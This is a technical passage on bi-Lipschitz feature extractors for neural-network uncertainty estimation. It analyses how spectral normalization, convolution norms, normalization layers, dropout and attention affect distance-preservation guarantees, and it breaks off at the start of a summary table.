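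Liu and colleagues (2020) expected the two bounds to favour a meaningful distance. In their 2022 paper, they concede that the technique seems at first glance to act on surface-level distance, and they offer a proposition to link that distance to a meaningful one.

Write d_S for the surface distance, such as pixel distance, d_X for the "semantic" distance, and ρ for the ratio d_X/d_S for a given pair of inputs. Suppose the extractor h satisfies the two-sided bound for d_S. Substituting d_S = d_X/ρ gives

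(L1/ρ) · d_X ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ (L2/ρ) · d_X.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two cases. In distance contraction, the meaning changes less than the surface, as when noise alters many pixels but not the content. Then ρ is below 1, so L1 remains a valid lower constant, but the upper constant grows to L2/ρ. In distance expansion, the meaning changes more than the surface, as when someone adds "not" to a sentence. Then ρ is above 1, so L2 remains a valid upper constant, but the lower constant shrinks to L1/ρ. (The published definition associates contraction with a large ρ, which contradicts its own formula.) Liu and colleagues conclude that a bound on surface distance also gives a basic but looser guarantee for semantic distance.

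The algebra is right, but the guarantee rules out little, because the constants can be chosen to fit any mismatch between pixels and meaning. If they may differ from pair to pair, every extractor that gives distinct inputs distinct features satisfies an inequality of this form. A useful bound needs the same two constants for all pairs, and the ratio of the upper constant to the lower then has to be multiplied by the largest ρ divided by the smallest. If ρ varies by a factor of 1,000 across pairs, the ratio of constants in the 12-block example can rise from 531,000 to 531 million.

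The identity map, an extractor that leaves its input unchanged, preserves pixel distance perfectly, with L1 = L2 = 1. The proposition therefore gives the tightest "semantic" guarantee to the raw pixels, so it cannot explain why learned features would reflect meaning better than pixels do.

Someone also has to choose the semantic distance. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues sketch it as a weighted combination of differences in attributes, such as the objects in a picture, their colour and the camera angle, and leave the weights to a domain expert. The two-variable problem from van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), in which only the sign of the first coordinate affects the label, shows why the training data don't determine these weights. For the same training inputs and labels, the input (1, 1000) is 500 away from (1, 0) if both weights are 0.5, but only 0.001 away if the weight on the second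 coordinate is one millionth.

The bound works poorly for either choice. An L1 of 1/4,096 guarantees a feature distance of only 0.24 between the two inputs, so their similarity can be as high as 0.97 and an abnormal medical reading may go unflagged. Yet with any L1 above zero, the features must also change with the temperature on a distant planet.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues recommend building known invariances into the network, and they use convolutions because shifting an image rarely changes what it shows. Such invariance also conflicts with a strict lower bound based on pixel distance. An extractor that ignored shifts completely would give an image and its shifted copy the same features, so its lower-bound constant L1 would be zero.

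### A global but loose guarantee

Liu and colleagues describe the guarantee as global, because it applies to the whole input space, but loose, because it sets the same limits in every direction, whether or not a change in that direction alters the meaning. They contrast it with data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples. Augmentation can teach the network that rotating a photograph doesn't matter and that adding "not" to a sentence does. They expect augmentation to preserve a meaningful distance better, but only near the training data, and it requires someone to know which alterations matter.

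Their experiments fit this account but don't prove it. For a CIFAR-10 network with a Gaussian-process output and no spectral normalization, an augmentation method called AugMix raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN images from 0.964 to 0.978. Liu and colleagues take such gains to confirm that augmentation improves distance awareness, but AUROC does not measure distances, and augmentation could help in other ways. In BERT, a pretrained language model, they applied spectral normalization to only one layer near the output. They did not normalize the pretrained layers because they thought pretraining already preserved distance well and found that more regularization could do harm.

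They also call strict distance preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is impossible when the extractor reduces the dimension, and undesirable because an extractor with L1 = L2 can only rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly scale its inputs. A linear output layer on top would be no better than a linear classifier on raw pixels, and a Gaussian process would be equivalent to one on raw pixels, apart from the length scale. To learn anything more, the extractor has to stretch some differences more than others.

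Liu and colleagues therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately. They argue that unconstrained training stretches the few directions that separate the classes to an extreme and leaves the network nearly insensitive to the rest, and that a moderate limit on stretching counteracts this. They recommend the smallest coefficient c that preserves the original network's accuracy, and they set no target value for L1.

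## How spectral normalization limits each layer

Spectral normalization keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below the coefficient c. Every training update changes the weights, so the norm has to be recomputed each time. Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration because a full singular value decomposition at every update would take a lot of computation. SNGP and DUE also use power iteration.

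### The algorithm

For each weight matrix W, the program stores a vector u of length 1, which starts out random. At every training update it goes through these steps:

1. Compute Wᵀu and divide it by its length. Call the result v.
2. Compute Wv and divide it by its length. The result replaces u.
3. Take σ̂ = uᵀWv, which equals the length of Wv, as the estimate of the spectral norm.
4. If σ̂ is greater than c, replace W by (c/σ̂)W. Otherwise leave W alone.
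5. Keep u for the next update.

Liu and colleagues (2022) state the rule in step 4 for SNGP. Steps 1 and 2 make up one round of power iteration. Each round scales the component of v along each singular direction in proportion to the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction that W stretches most soon dominates.

Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose singular values are √45, or about 6.7082, and √5, or about 2.24. Starting from u = (1, 0), three rounds give:

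| Round | v | u | Estimate σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.600, 0.800) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.781, 0.625) | (0.351, 0.936) | 6.672 |
| 3 | (0.716, 0.698) | (0.320, 0.947) | 6.7077 |

The vector v approaches (0.707, 0.707), the direction that this matrix stretches most. In each round, the part of v perpendicular to this direction shrinks by a factor of 45/5 = 9 relative to the part along it.

Suppose c is 0.95. If the program uses the estimate from round 3, it multiplies W by 0.95/6.7077, and the true norm becomes 0.9501. If it used the estimate from round 1, it would multiply W by 0.95/5, and the true norm would be 1.27. A residual block with that layer as its branch would then have no guaranteed lower bound, even though c is below 1.

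### Why the estimate is too low, and why one round usually suffices

The estimate is the factor by which W stretches one vector, v, so it cannot exceed the spectral norm, which is the maximum over all vectors. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, conclude that the estimate is too low until the iteration has converged. Rescaling a layer with an estimate that is too low leaves the layer above its cap.

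They add that convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal. This causes little error in the estimate, because W stretches any mixture of the two directions by a factor between the two values. If the second value is 99% of the first, an estimate that never separates the two directions is at most 1% too low.

One round per update is usually enough because the stored u is already nearly right. If an update adds a matrix of spectral norm 0.01 to W, the true norm rises by at most 0.01 and the estimate from the old vectors falls by at most 0.01, so the gap widens by at most 0.02. The next round can only raise the estimate. This argument is weaker for large updates, which can widen the gap more.

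Miyato and colleagues tracked the norms of seven convolutional layers in a GAN discriminator, with a target of 1 and one round per update. Most norms stayed within 0.05 of the target. The norms of the sixth and seventh layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training and then settled near 1. For a branch with c = 0.95, an error of 0.05 is enough to bring the norm to 1, so it makes sense to leave a wider margin or run more rounds. Jiang and colleagues make both c and the number of rounds settings of the algorithm.

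### A cap, a fixed norm or a penalty

Miyato and colleagues always divide W by its estimated norm, which fixes the norm at about 1. This enlarges the weights of any layer whose norm is below 1, so a layer with norm 0.2 has its weights multiplied by five. This is acceptable in a discriminator, which needs only an upper bound. In a residual network, a block whose branch has α = 0.2 is guaranteed to preserve at least 80% of every distance, and rescaling the branch to a norm of 1 would reduce that guaranteed minimum to zero.

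The capped rule leaves a weight matrix W unchanged when its estimated spectral norm σ̂ is at or below the cap c, so it does not strengthen weak branches. It can also be written as W/max(1, σ̂/c), the form used by Gouk and colleagues and in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018). The 2018 paper chose a cap over a fixed norm because supervised training was faster with it in practice.

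*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) takes an older approach, adding a term to the loss that penalizes large spectral norms. Training balances this penalty against accuracy, so a norm can still exceed 1 if that lowers the total loss. Gouk and colleagues object that the penalty acts on the sum of the norms, whereas the Lipschitz bound depends on their product. For example, norms of 2 and 2 have the same sum as norms of 0.1 and 3.9, but their products are 4 and 0.39.

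In experiments on CIFAR-10, VGG19, a plain convolutional network, reached 88.98% accuracy with a hard cap and 87.30% with the penalty. With a Wide ResNet, the difference was only 0.06 percentage points. The two methods measured the norm of a convolution differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hard cap.

Implementations of the hard limit also differ in which matrix they store. Gouk and colleagues let the optimizer update W, then overwrite it with the rescaled matrix. Miyato and colleagues keep the raw W, run the network with a rescaled copy and propagate gradients through the rescaling. This subtracts a multiple of uvᵀ, the matrix that represents the most-stretched direction, from the gradient. They interpret the subtraction as an adaptive penalty that keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

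### A convolution has two norms

A convolutional layer applies the same small array of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. The layer is a linear map from the whole input to the whole output, so it has a spectral norm, but the matrix of that map is very large. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives its size for a typical first layer of an ImageNet network as 802,816 by 150,528.

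Miyato and colleagues avoid this matrix by reshaping the kernel and normalizing the result. A 3×3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels becomes a matrix with 64 rows and 576 columns. The reshaped matrix maps one 3×3 patch of the input to the output at one position. The full convolution applies it at every position, to overlapping patches.

A 3×3 blur on a single channel shows how the norm of the reshaped kernel can differ from the operator norm of the convolution. All nine weights are 1/9, so each output pixel is the average of nine input pixels. The reshaped kernel is a row of nine numbers, and its norm is the length of that row, √(9/81) = 1/3. But a uniformly grey image passes through the blur unchanged, at least away from the edges, so the convolution's operator norm is 1. Normalizing the reshaped kernel to 0.95 would multiply the weights by 2.85 and raise the operator norm to 2.85.

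For a 3×3 kernel, the norm of the convolutional layer can be at most three times T, the norm of the reshaped kernel. The output at each position is at most T times as long as its input patch. Each input pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so the patches' squared lengths sum to at most nine times the squared length of the image. The whole output is therefore at most √9 · T = 3T times as long as the image. Singla and Feizi prove the general version, with a factor of √(hw) for a kernel of height h and width w.

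The error is also always in the unsafe direction, because T can underestimate the layer's operator norm but never overestimate it. If an image is zero except on one patch, and that patch holds the values that the reshaped matrix stretches most, by a factor of T, then the output at that position alone is T times as long as the input. The operator norm is therefore at least T.

Singla and Feizi list values from which both norms can be computed for 17 convolutions in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the sixteen 3×3 layers, the operator norm is between 1.6 and 2.7 times the reshaped norm, with a median of about 2.4. The first layer has a 7×7 kernel, so its ratio could be as high as 7, and it is 3.9. This network was trained without spectral normalization, and the ratios may differ in networks trained with it. If they are similar, a 3×3 layer whose reshaped norm is capped at 0.95 has an operator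 norm of roughly 2.3.

Miyato and colleagues note that stride and padding change the norm of a convolution, but only by a fixed constant. Not knowing that constant is acceptable when the goal is stable GAN training, but the proof for residual blocks requires the residual branch to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. A factor of 2.4 can therefore determine whether the guarantee holds. Capping the reshaped norm of each 3×3 layer below 1/3 preserves the guarantee while still using the method that needs less computation.

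### Measuring the operator itself

Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution without constructing its matrix W. The algorithm uses W only to compute Wv and Wᵀu. The first product is an ordinary convolution, and the second is a transposed convolution, which backpropagation already uses to carry gradients through the layer. The stored vector has the shape of the layer's output. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass through the layer for a single example, which is little computation next to a whole batch, and the result reflects the layer's padding and stride. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) nevertheless says the power method makes training prohibitively slow. That is a fair concern if one runs many rounds at every update, but less so with one round.

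DUE uses this version. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) describe their implementation as exact for fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions, and as a lower bound on the exact value for larger kernels. In a 1×1 convolution the patches don't overlap, so the reshaped norm and the operator norm are the same.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, compute all the singular values exactly, assuming a stride of 1 and an image that wraps around, so that a kernel reaching past the right edge picks up pixels from the left. Such a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately. With one channel, the singular values are the magnitudes of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform. For the blur, the magnitude at frequency zero is the sum of the weights, which is 1. With m channels, each frequency has its own m×m matrix, and the layer's singular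 values are those of all these matrices combined. A layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 image has 1,024 such matrices and 65,536 singular values, while its reshaped kernel has only 64.

The computation takes two lines of code. With all the singular values known, one can also clip the large ones and leave the rest unchanged, whereas spectral normalization shrinks every direction by the same factor. With a cap of 3, clipping would keep the smaller singular value of the 2×2 matrix above at 2.24, but rescaling would reduce it to 1. Singla and Feizi report that Sedghi and colleagues clip only once every 100 updates to save time. Clipping lowered the test error of a residual network on CIFAR-10 from 6.2% to 5.3%.

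Real layers usually pad the image with zeros, but for the blur on a 32×32 image this lowers the norm only from 1 to 0.994. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that the error of wrap-around approximations can be large for other types of layer. Stride is more likely to cause a large error, because a convolution with stride 2 computes only a quarter of the outputs, which roughly halves the norm of the blur. According to *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), no practical algorithm was then known to list all the singular values of a strided convolution, though power iteration still finds the largest and, with a modification, the smallest. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* mentions a later extension of the Fourier method to strides.

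### Bounds from above

An upper bound on a layer's norm guarantees that the norm stays below the cap if the program keeps the bound below it. Singla and Feizi reshape the kernel in four ways, take the smallest of the four norms and multiply it by √(hw). On the sixteen 3×3 layers of the ResNet-18, their bound exceeds the exact norm by between 2% and 55%. Computing it took about 0.03 seconds per layer on a graphics processor, compared with 3 to 16 seconds for the Fourier method and up to about 1 second for operator-level power iteration. Because the bound overestimates the norm, some layers are held well below the cap.

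*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) gives an upper bound on the spectral norm that tightens quickly. Each round replaces a matrix G by GᵀG, which squares every singular value, so the largest grows much faster than the rest. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is at least as large as the spectral norm, and taking the appropriate root of it undoes the squaring. For the 2×2 matrix above, the successive bounds are 7.07, 6.73 and 6.7083. The true value is 6.7082, and power iteration reached 6.7077 from below. For convolutions, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* notes that the method bounds the norm of the wrap-around approximation.

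More recent work mostly speeds up the exact computation. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) replaces the fast Fourier transform with local Fourier analysis, which relies on a convolution applying the same operation at every position. This gives all the singular values in time that grows linearly with the size of the problem. The theoretical saving is modest for typical layers, because the time in Sedghi and colleagues' formula is proportional to m + log n for m channels and an n×n image, and log n is small compared with m when m = 64 and n = 32.

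*Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) avoids having to estimate the spectral norm by storing the weights as Fourier coefficients. In one dimension with a single channel, the exact norm is the largest coefficient in magnitude. The layer has to be a wrap-around convolution, so the method cannot be added to an existing network that uses zero padding. The paper also shows that weights drawn from its prior are very unlikely to have large norms, but training can change the weights so that this no longer holds.

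### From layers to a whole branch

The caps on the layers in a branch multiply, so two convolutions capped at c = 0.95, with ReLU activations, give the branch a Lipschitz constant α ≤ 0.95² ≈ 0.90. If c is above 1, the product grows with each layer. Any batch normalization in the branch multiplies the bound by another factor.

The product usually overestimates the Lipschitz constant, because a distance grows by the full product only if the first layer's output points in the direction the second layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the second layer does the opposite. Both layers have norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. An activation such as ReLU can reduce the constant further by setting coordinates to zero between the layers.

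This slack can compensate for norms that are estimated too low, but not reliably. If two layers capped at 0.95 both have a true norm of 1.27 and the directions they stretch most line up, the branch can have a Lipschitz constant of 1.6, even though the formula gives a bound of 0.90.

### Certifying the bound after training

Once training ends, the weights are fixed and a slower, safer calculation becomes practical. The certificate for a branch is the product of upper bounds on each layer's operator norm, multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of everything else in the branch. If the result is below 1, the branch is contractive. Running power iteration for many more rounds gives a good estimate of each norm but not a certificate, because each value is still a lower bound.

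For fully connected layers, a singular value decomposition gives the norm up to rounding error. Sums alone give an upper bound, because the square of the spectral norm is at most the largest column sum of absolute weights times the largest row sum. For the 2×2 matrix above, these sums are 7 and 9, so the bound is √63, or about 7.9. Gouk and colleagues show how to compute both sums exactly for convolutions, in time proportional to the number of weights.

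The Fourier method also gives an upper bound on the norm of a 3×3 convolution with zero padding. If we add one row and one column of zeros to a 32×32 image and let the resulting 33×33 image wrap around, the kernel reads zeros wherever it reaches past an edge of the original image, just as it does with zero padding. The zero-padded layer's outputs are therefore a subset of the wrap-around layer's outputs, so the zero-padded layer's norm can't be larger. The bound also holds for strided convolutions, because a stride only discards outputs, but it is looser.

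Activation functions rarely make it difficult to bound a layer's Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. Earlier papers used 1 for both, which is a valid upper bound but constrains the network more than necessary.

If the product is above 1, the branch may still be contractive, and a tighter bound might prove it. Luo and colleagues review methods that bound several layers jointly, using convex relaxations or relaxed integer programs. They also describe a numerical search for the input at which a function's gradient is largest. For a branch with many outputs, the search would instead maximize the spectral norm of the branch's matrix of derivatives. Finding a single input where this norm exceeds 1 proves that the branch is not contractive, but failing to find one does not prove that it is.

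## Network components that break the guarantee

Image classifiers and transformers usually contain components that push a branch's certificate above 1, or that sit outside the branches, where the certificate doesn't apply. A component inside a branch only has to limit how much it stretches distances between inputs, because the shortcut keeps the inputs apart. A component on the main path (the shortcut itself and everything after the addition) must also avoid merging inputs, because no other route preserves the differences it removes.

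### Coefficients above 1

The proof needs each residual branch to have a Lipschitz constant α below 1, which the usual spectral normalization coefficients don't ensure. DUE and DDU use c = 3 for image classifiers, and SNGP uses c = 6 for a Wide ResNet. With two convolutions at these limits, the bound on α is 9 or 36, before counting anything else in the branch. For 12 such blocks, the upper bound is still finite, at 10¹² for c = 3 and about 7 × 10¹⁸ for c = 6, but the proof no longer gives a positive lower bound.

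A cap of 3 doesn't rule out total collapse, because the branch g(x) = −x cancels the shortcut and has a Lipschitz constant of only 1. A single layer's norm can still exceed 1 if the product of the norms in its branch stays below 1. For example, a branch whose two layers have norms of 3 and 0.3 has a bound of 0.9.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) used a coefficient of 0.95 in their one- and two-dimensional experiments and 3 on CIFAR-10. Their pictures of well-behaved uncertainty in the plane therefore come from networks designed to meet the condition, unlike their CIFAR-10 results. The guarantee is weak even in the plane, because it allows four blocks with α = 0.95 to shrink a distance to 0.05⁴, or about six millionths, of its original value.

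Liu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a network can lose the bi-Lipschitz property when c is large. They recommend trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2. They found that values between 0.95 and 1 suffice for the dense layers of a transformer, while convolutions need larger values to keep their accuracy. They suspect that spectral normalization controls the norm of a convolution imprecisely, and that batch normalization and dropout rescale the layers in unexpected ways.

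For dense layers, a cap of 0.95 can still be slightly too high. Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives its maximum slope as 1.1289. Two dense layers capped at 0.95 with a GeLU between them therefore have a Lipschitz bound of 0.95² × 1.1289, or about 1.02. Dividing the GeLU by its maximum slope, as that paper does, lowers the bound to 0.90.

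### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current training batch, then multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. After training, the layer uses stored averages of the mean and variance, so it becomes a fixed map:

output = γ · (x − mean)/√Var + β, separately for each channel.

Batch normalization multiplies distances within a channel by |γ/√Var|, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors across channels. For example, a channel with γ = 1 and variance 0.01 gives a constant of at least 10.

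SNGP normalizes only the convolutions, which leaves batch normalization's scaling factors unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured these factors in 15 Wide ResNets with ordinary softmax outputs and no spectral normalization. The constants reached about 12, and 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. Each residual branch of a Wide ResNet applies the sequence batch normalization, ReLU, convolution twice. In an extreme case where both batch normalizations had a constant of 12 and both convolutions a norm of 6, the bound for the branch would be 12² × 6², or 5,184. Even factors slightly above 1 are enough to invalidate a certificate based on the convolutions alone.

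Batch normalization can also undo spectral normalization. If spectral normalization halves a convolution's weights, the standard deviation of the output halves too. A batch normalization directly after the convolution divides by this standard deviation, which cancels the rescaling except for the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the variance. Rescaling the first convolution in a Wide ResNet's branch therefore has almost no effect on the network's output. The second convolution feeds the addition, so no later normalization in the branch cancels the cap on its spectral norm. The measured constants may also understate those in networks with spectral normalization, because a smaller variance makes γ/√Var larger.

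DUE extends the cap to batch normalization. It computes max |γ/√Var| from the running variance and, if the result exceeds the cap, scales down every γ in the layer by the same factor. Suppose two channels have γ = 1 and variances of 0.01 and 1, so their factors are 10 and 1. With a cap of 3, both values of γ fall to 0.3 and the factors become 3 and 0.3. One channel with a small variance can thus scale down every channel in the layer. A noisy estimate of the variance can also make training unstable, so van Amersfoort and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging the variance slowly, with a momentum of 0.99.

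The normalized version gives the whole network an upper bound that the designer sets in advance. It doesn't restore the lower bound at c = 3, because a branch with two convolutions and two batch normalizations, each capped at 3, has an upper bound of 3⁴ = 81. A Wide ResNet also applies batch normalization and ReLU after its final block. These are on the main path, so a channel with γ = 0 loses all its information whatever the branches do.

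### Why capping the weights is not enough during training

During training, batch normalization uses the statistics of the current batch, so the features of one image depend on the other images in it. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) treat the whole batch as a single input, a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer of their network multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all distances, and then rescales every column to length 1. They prove that the network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, even though it has no activation functions and every weight matrix has spectral norm 1.

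A batch of two examples with two features shows how. Let the columns be (1, 0) and (1, δ), where δ is tiny, and let every layer rotate the two features by 30 degrees and then rescale the columns. The rotation turns one column into a difference of the old ones, in which the shared part largely cancels, and the rescaling magnifies what remains. While the angle between the columns is small, it doubles at each layer, so after 20 layers it is about a million times larger. If δ is exactly zero, the columns stay parallel. The distance between two batches that initially differ by only δ therefore roughly doubles at each layer.

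The general proof uses the same kind of pair, a matrix with linearly dependent columns and a nearby matrix with linearly independent columns. Soleymani and colleagues extend the proof to batch normalization with mean subtraction and to networks with ReLU. They also attach a linear classifier to their network and prove that a perturbation whose size shrinks exponentially with depth can change the classifier's decision.

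Their experiments show that such pairs are unusual. In a network with two features per layer, the constructed pairs moved apart exponentially, but for random pairs of nearby inputs the median and 95th percentile of the stretch hardly changed with depth. The construction also has no shortcut connections, and it doesn't describe a finished feature extractor, which uses stored statistics and processes each image separately, so the simple constant max |γ/√Var| applies. The theorem does show that capping the weights alone can't guarantee a stable network while batch normalization uses the current batch.

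Soleymani and colleagues also tested a ResNet56 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization. They treated each image as a matrix and found that noise altering only its singular values did much less harm than pixel noise of the same energy. The theory predicts this, because pixel noise adds new directions to a nearly low-rank image. But the network might tolerate singular-value noise better for other reasons, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalization.

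### Learned projections on the shortcut

When a block changes the number of channels or the size of the image, a ResNet usually replaces the plain shortcut with a learned linear projection P, so that the block computes Px + g(x). If s and S are the smallest and largest factors by which P scales a distance, the same triangle inequalities as before give

(s − α)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (S + α)‖x − y‖.

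The branch's Lipschitz constant α now has to be below s, the smallest singular value of P, so α < 1 is no longer enough. Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, S, and can also reduce s. If P has singular values of 3 and 0.3, capping S at 1 scales them to 1 and 0.1, and the branch then needs α < 0.1.

In the 28-layer Wide ResNet, the first block expands 16 channels to 160. A projection that adds channels can have s above zero, but training doesn't enforce this. A simple fix is to fill the new channels with zeros, which preserves every distance exactly. Later blocks double the number of channels and halve the height and width, so the shortcut outputs half as many numbers as it receives, and s is zero for any linear map that does this.

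The standard projection for those later blocks is a 1×1 convolution with stride 2. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that its output depends only on the top-left pixel of each 2×2 patch, so the other three pixels have no effect on the shortcut. In DDU they replace it with average pooling, which makes the shortcut respond to a change in any single pixel. The lower bound is still zero, because patches with the same average give the same output.

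### ReLU after the addition

The original ResNet applies a ReLU after the addition, so each block computes ReLU(x + g(x)). This preserves the upper bound but not the lower bound, even when g has a Lipschitz constant of 0. For example, if g(x) = −1 for every x, the block maps every number between 0 and 1 to 0.

In such a network, the previous block's ReLU has already set negative values to zero, so the shortcut carries only nonnegative values. The next ReLU loses information only where adding the branch's output makes the sum negative. How often that happens depends on the branch's outputs, including the contribution of its biases, which spectral normalization doesn't limit.

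Moving the activation into the branch solves the problem, because the block then computes x + g(x) exactly. Wide ResNets do this, except for the ReLU after the last block.

DDU also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. On the main path, each leaky ReLU preserves at least 1% of every distance. Twelve in a row guarantee only 10⁻²⁴ of the original distance, so the change helps mainly because negative values still affect the features, rather than because of the bound.

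Mukhoti and colleagues report that the pooling change improves uncertainty estimates without reducing accuracy and that leaky ReLU makes the features even more sensitive. Their ablations vary the architecture, spectral normalization and the uncertainty score, so they don't show how much either change contributes to DDU's results.

### Layer normalization

Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which works on one feature vector at a time. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. The vectors (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (11, 12, 13) all become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the scale and shift. In general, x and 2x map to nearly the same point, and they differ only because implementations add a small constant to the variance.

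Layer normalization on the main path makes any useful lower bound impossible. The original BERT applies it there after every addition, and many newer transformers apply it to the final features. The loss may be modest in practice, since layer normalization removes only the mean and length of a BERT-base vector, which has 768 dimensions. Liu and colleagues tried it as an optional step directly before SNGP's Gaussian process and found that performance was not sensitive to it. Layer normalization can therefore break the guarantee without much effect on benchmark results.

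Layer normalization can also break the upper bound. It maps the vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which stretches the distance between them a thousandfold, and this factor grows without limit as the entries within each vector get closer together. Adding a stabilizing constant of 10⁻⁵ to the variance limits the factor to about 316 when the learned scale is 1. Placing layer normalization inside the residual branch leaves the shortcut unchanged, but the branch is then far from contractive unless its other layers compensate.

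*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) discusses LipsFormer, a transformer that replaces layer normalization, attention and the ordinary shortcut with Lipschitz versions. Its normalization subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so there is a fixed limit on how much it can stretch distances. The normalization still maps (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to the same point, which is harmless in a branch but not on the main path.

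### Dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction p of the values to zero during training and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.1, it can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.11, and on the main path it can erase the difference between two inputs. Software normally switches dropout off for predictions, so it affects neither bound then.

The exception is Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by leaving dropout on at test time and averaging several random passes. The same image then gets different features on each pass. Since the image's distance from itself is zero, no finite Lipschitz constant can bound that difference. A bound can hold only when the set of dropped values is fixed, and the certificate must then include the factor 1/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate.

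### Dot-product attention

Attention lets each part of the input, called a token, use information from the others. In an image transformer, a token usually represents a patch of the image. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token. To produce the output for one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, converts the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and uses them to compute a weighted average of all the values.

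Brau and colleagues note that feed-forward networks built from standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and each is its own query, key and value. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If we move it slightly, the weights shift towards 10 or −10 and its output moves about 67 times as far. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the factor is about 6,700, and it grows with the square of their size.

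Because the attention branch has no upper Lipschitz bound, the residual block also loses its guaranteed lower bound. Attention can cancel the shortcut even when it doesn't increase distances between inputs. With a single token, the attention output is that token's value, so a value matrix that multiplies by −1 makes the block send every input to zero.

Bounds do exist for inputs of limited size. Luo and colleagues review several, which grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) criticizes earlier local bounds for treating the norms of inputs and weights separately and ignoring the attention weights themselves. The example supports this criticism. If the first token is 1 instead of 0, nearly all its attention goes to the token at 10, and a small change in the first token moves its output by less than a hundredth as much.

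Layer normalization before attention helps by limiting the length of each token. With 384 features per token and a learned scale of 1, the length is at most √384, or about 20. For fixed weights, layer normalization and attention together then have a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is not guaranteed to be below 1.

Several repairs change the attention layer or its inputs:

- Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, which Brau and colleagues also discuss. In the example, the tokens at 10 and −10 then get almost no weight from the token at 0, so its output stays close to the token itself. If queries and keys share their weights, this attention has a global Lipschitz constant. Dividing the output by a slightly larger number gives a contractive branch, which restores both bounds.
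- *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* proves that dot-product attention is 1-Lipschitz if its inputs have norm 1. Otherwise the bound is max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) for queries q, keys k and values v, which is 9 if all three norms are 3. The paper combines such constants layer by layer into an upper bound for the whole transformer. It adds constants where the network adds outputs, and this gives no lower bound.
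- *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers that resemble steps of gradient descent. Each is 1-Lipschitz in the token if the step size lies in a certain range, which depends on the set of possible inputs, so the designer has to track that set from layer to layer. This too is only an upper bound. A gradient step of size 1 on the function x²/2, for example, is 1-Lipschitz but sends every x to 0.

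*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* mentions ShiftViT and LipShiFT, which use shifting operations instead of attention. Shifting values cannot increase the distance between two inputs, but values shifted past the edge of the image are lost.

Transformers are sometimes called "bi-Lipschitz" even when the map from image to features has neither a lower nor an upper Lipschitz bound. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, add a head of two linear layers with random weights to a pretrained vision transformer and call the result bi-Lipschitz-constrained. Spectral normalization makes the head approximately 1-Lipschitz, but the transformer below it keeps its ordinary attention and layer normalization. Schäfer and colleagues state that they enforce only the head's upper bound. For the lower bound, they assume pretraining has prevented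 collapse.

That assumption may be reasonable, but their main application doesn't test it. They look for wrong labels in training data by combining the head's uncertainty with a nearest-neighbour score. When 15% of the labels are wrong, the combination finds more than 93% of the wrong ones. But the nearest-neighbour score uses features from a separate, unconstrained ResNet-50, so this result is not evidence that the transformer preserves distances.

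### Components and repairs

The table assumes trained weights and, for batch normalization, stored statistics.

| Component | Bound lost | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient c above 1 | Lower; the upper bound becomes very loose | Keep the product of all factors in the branch below 1 |
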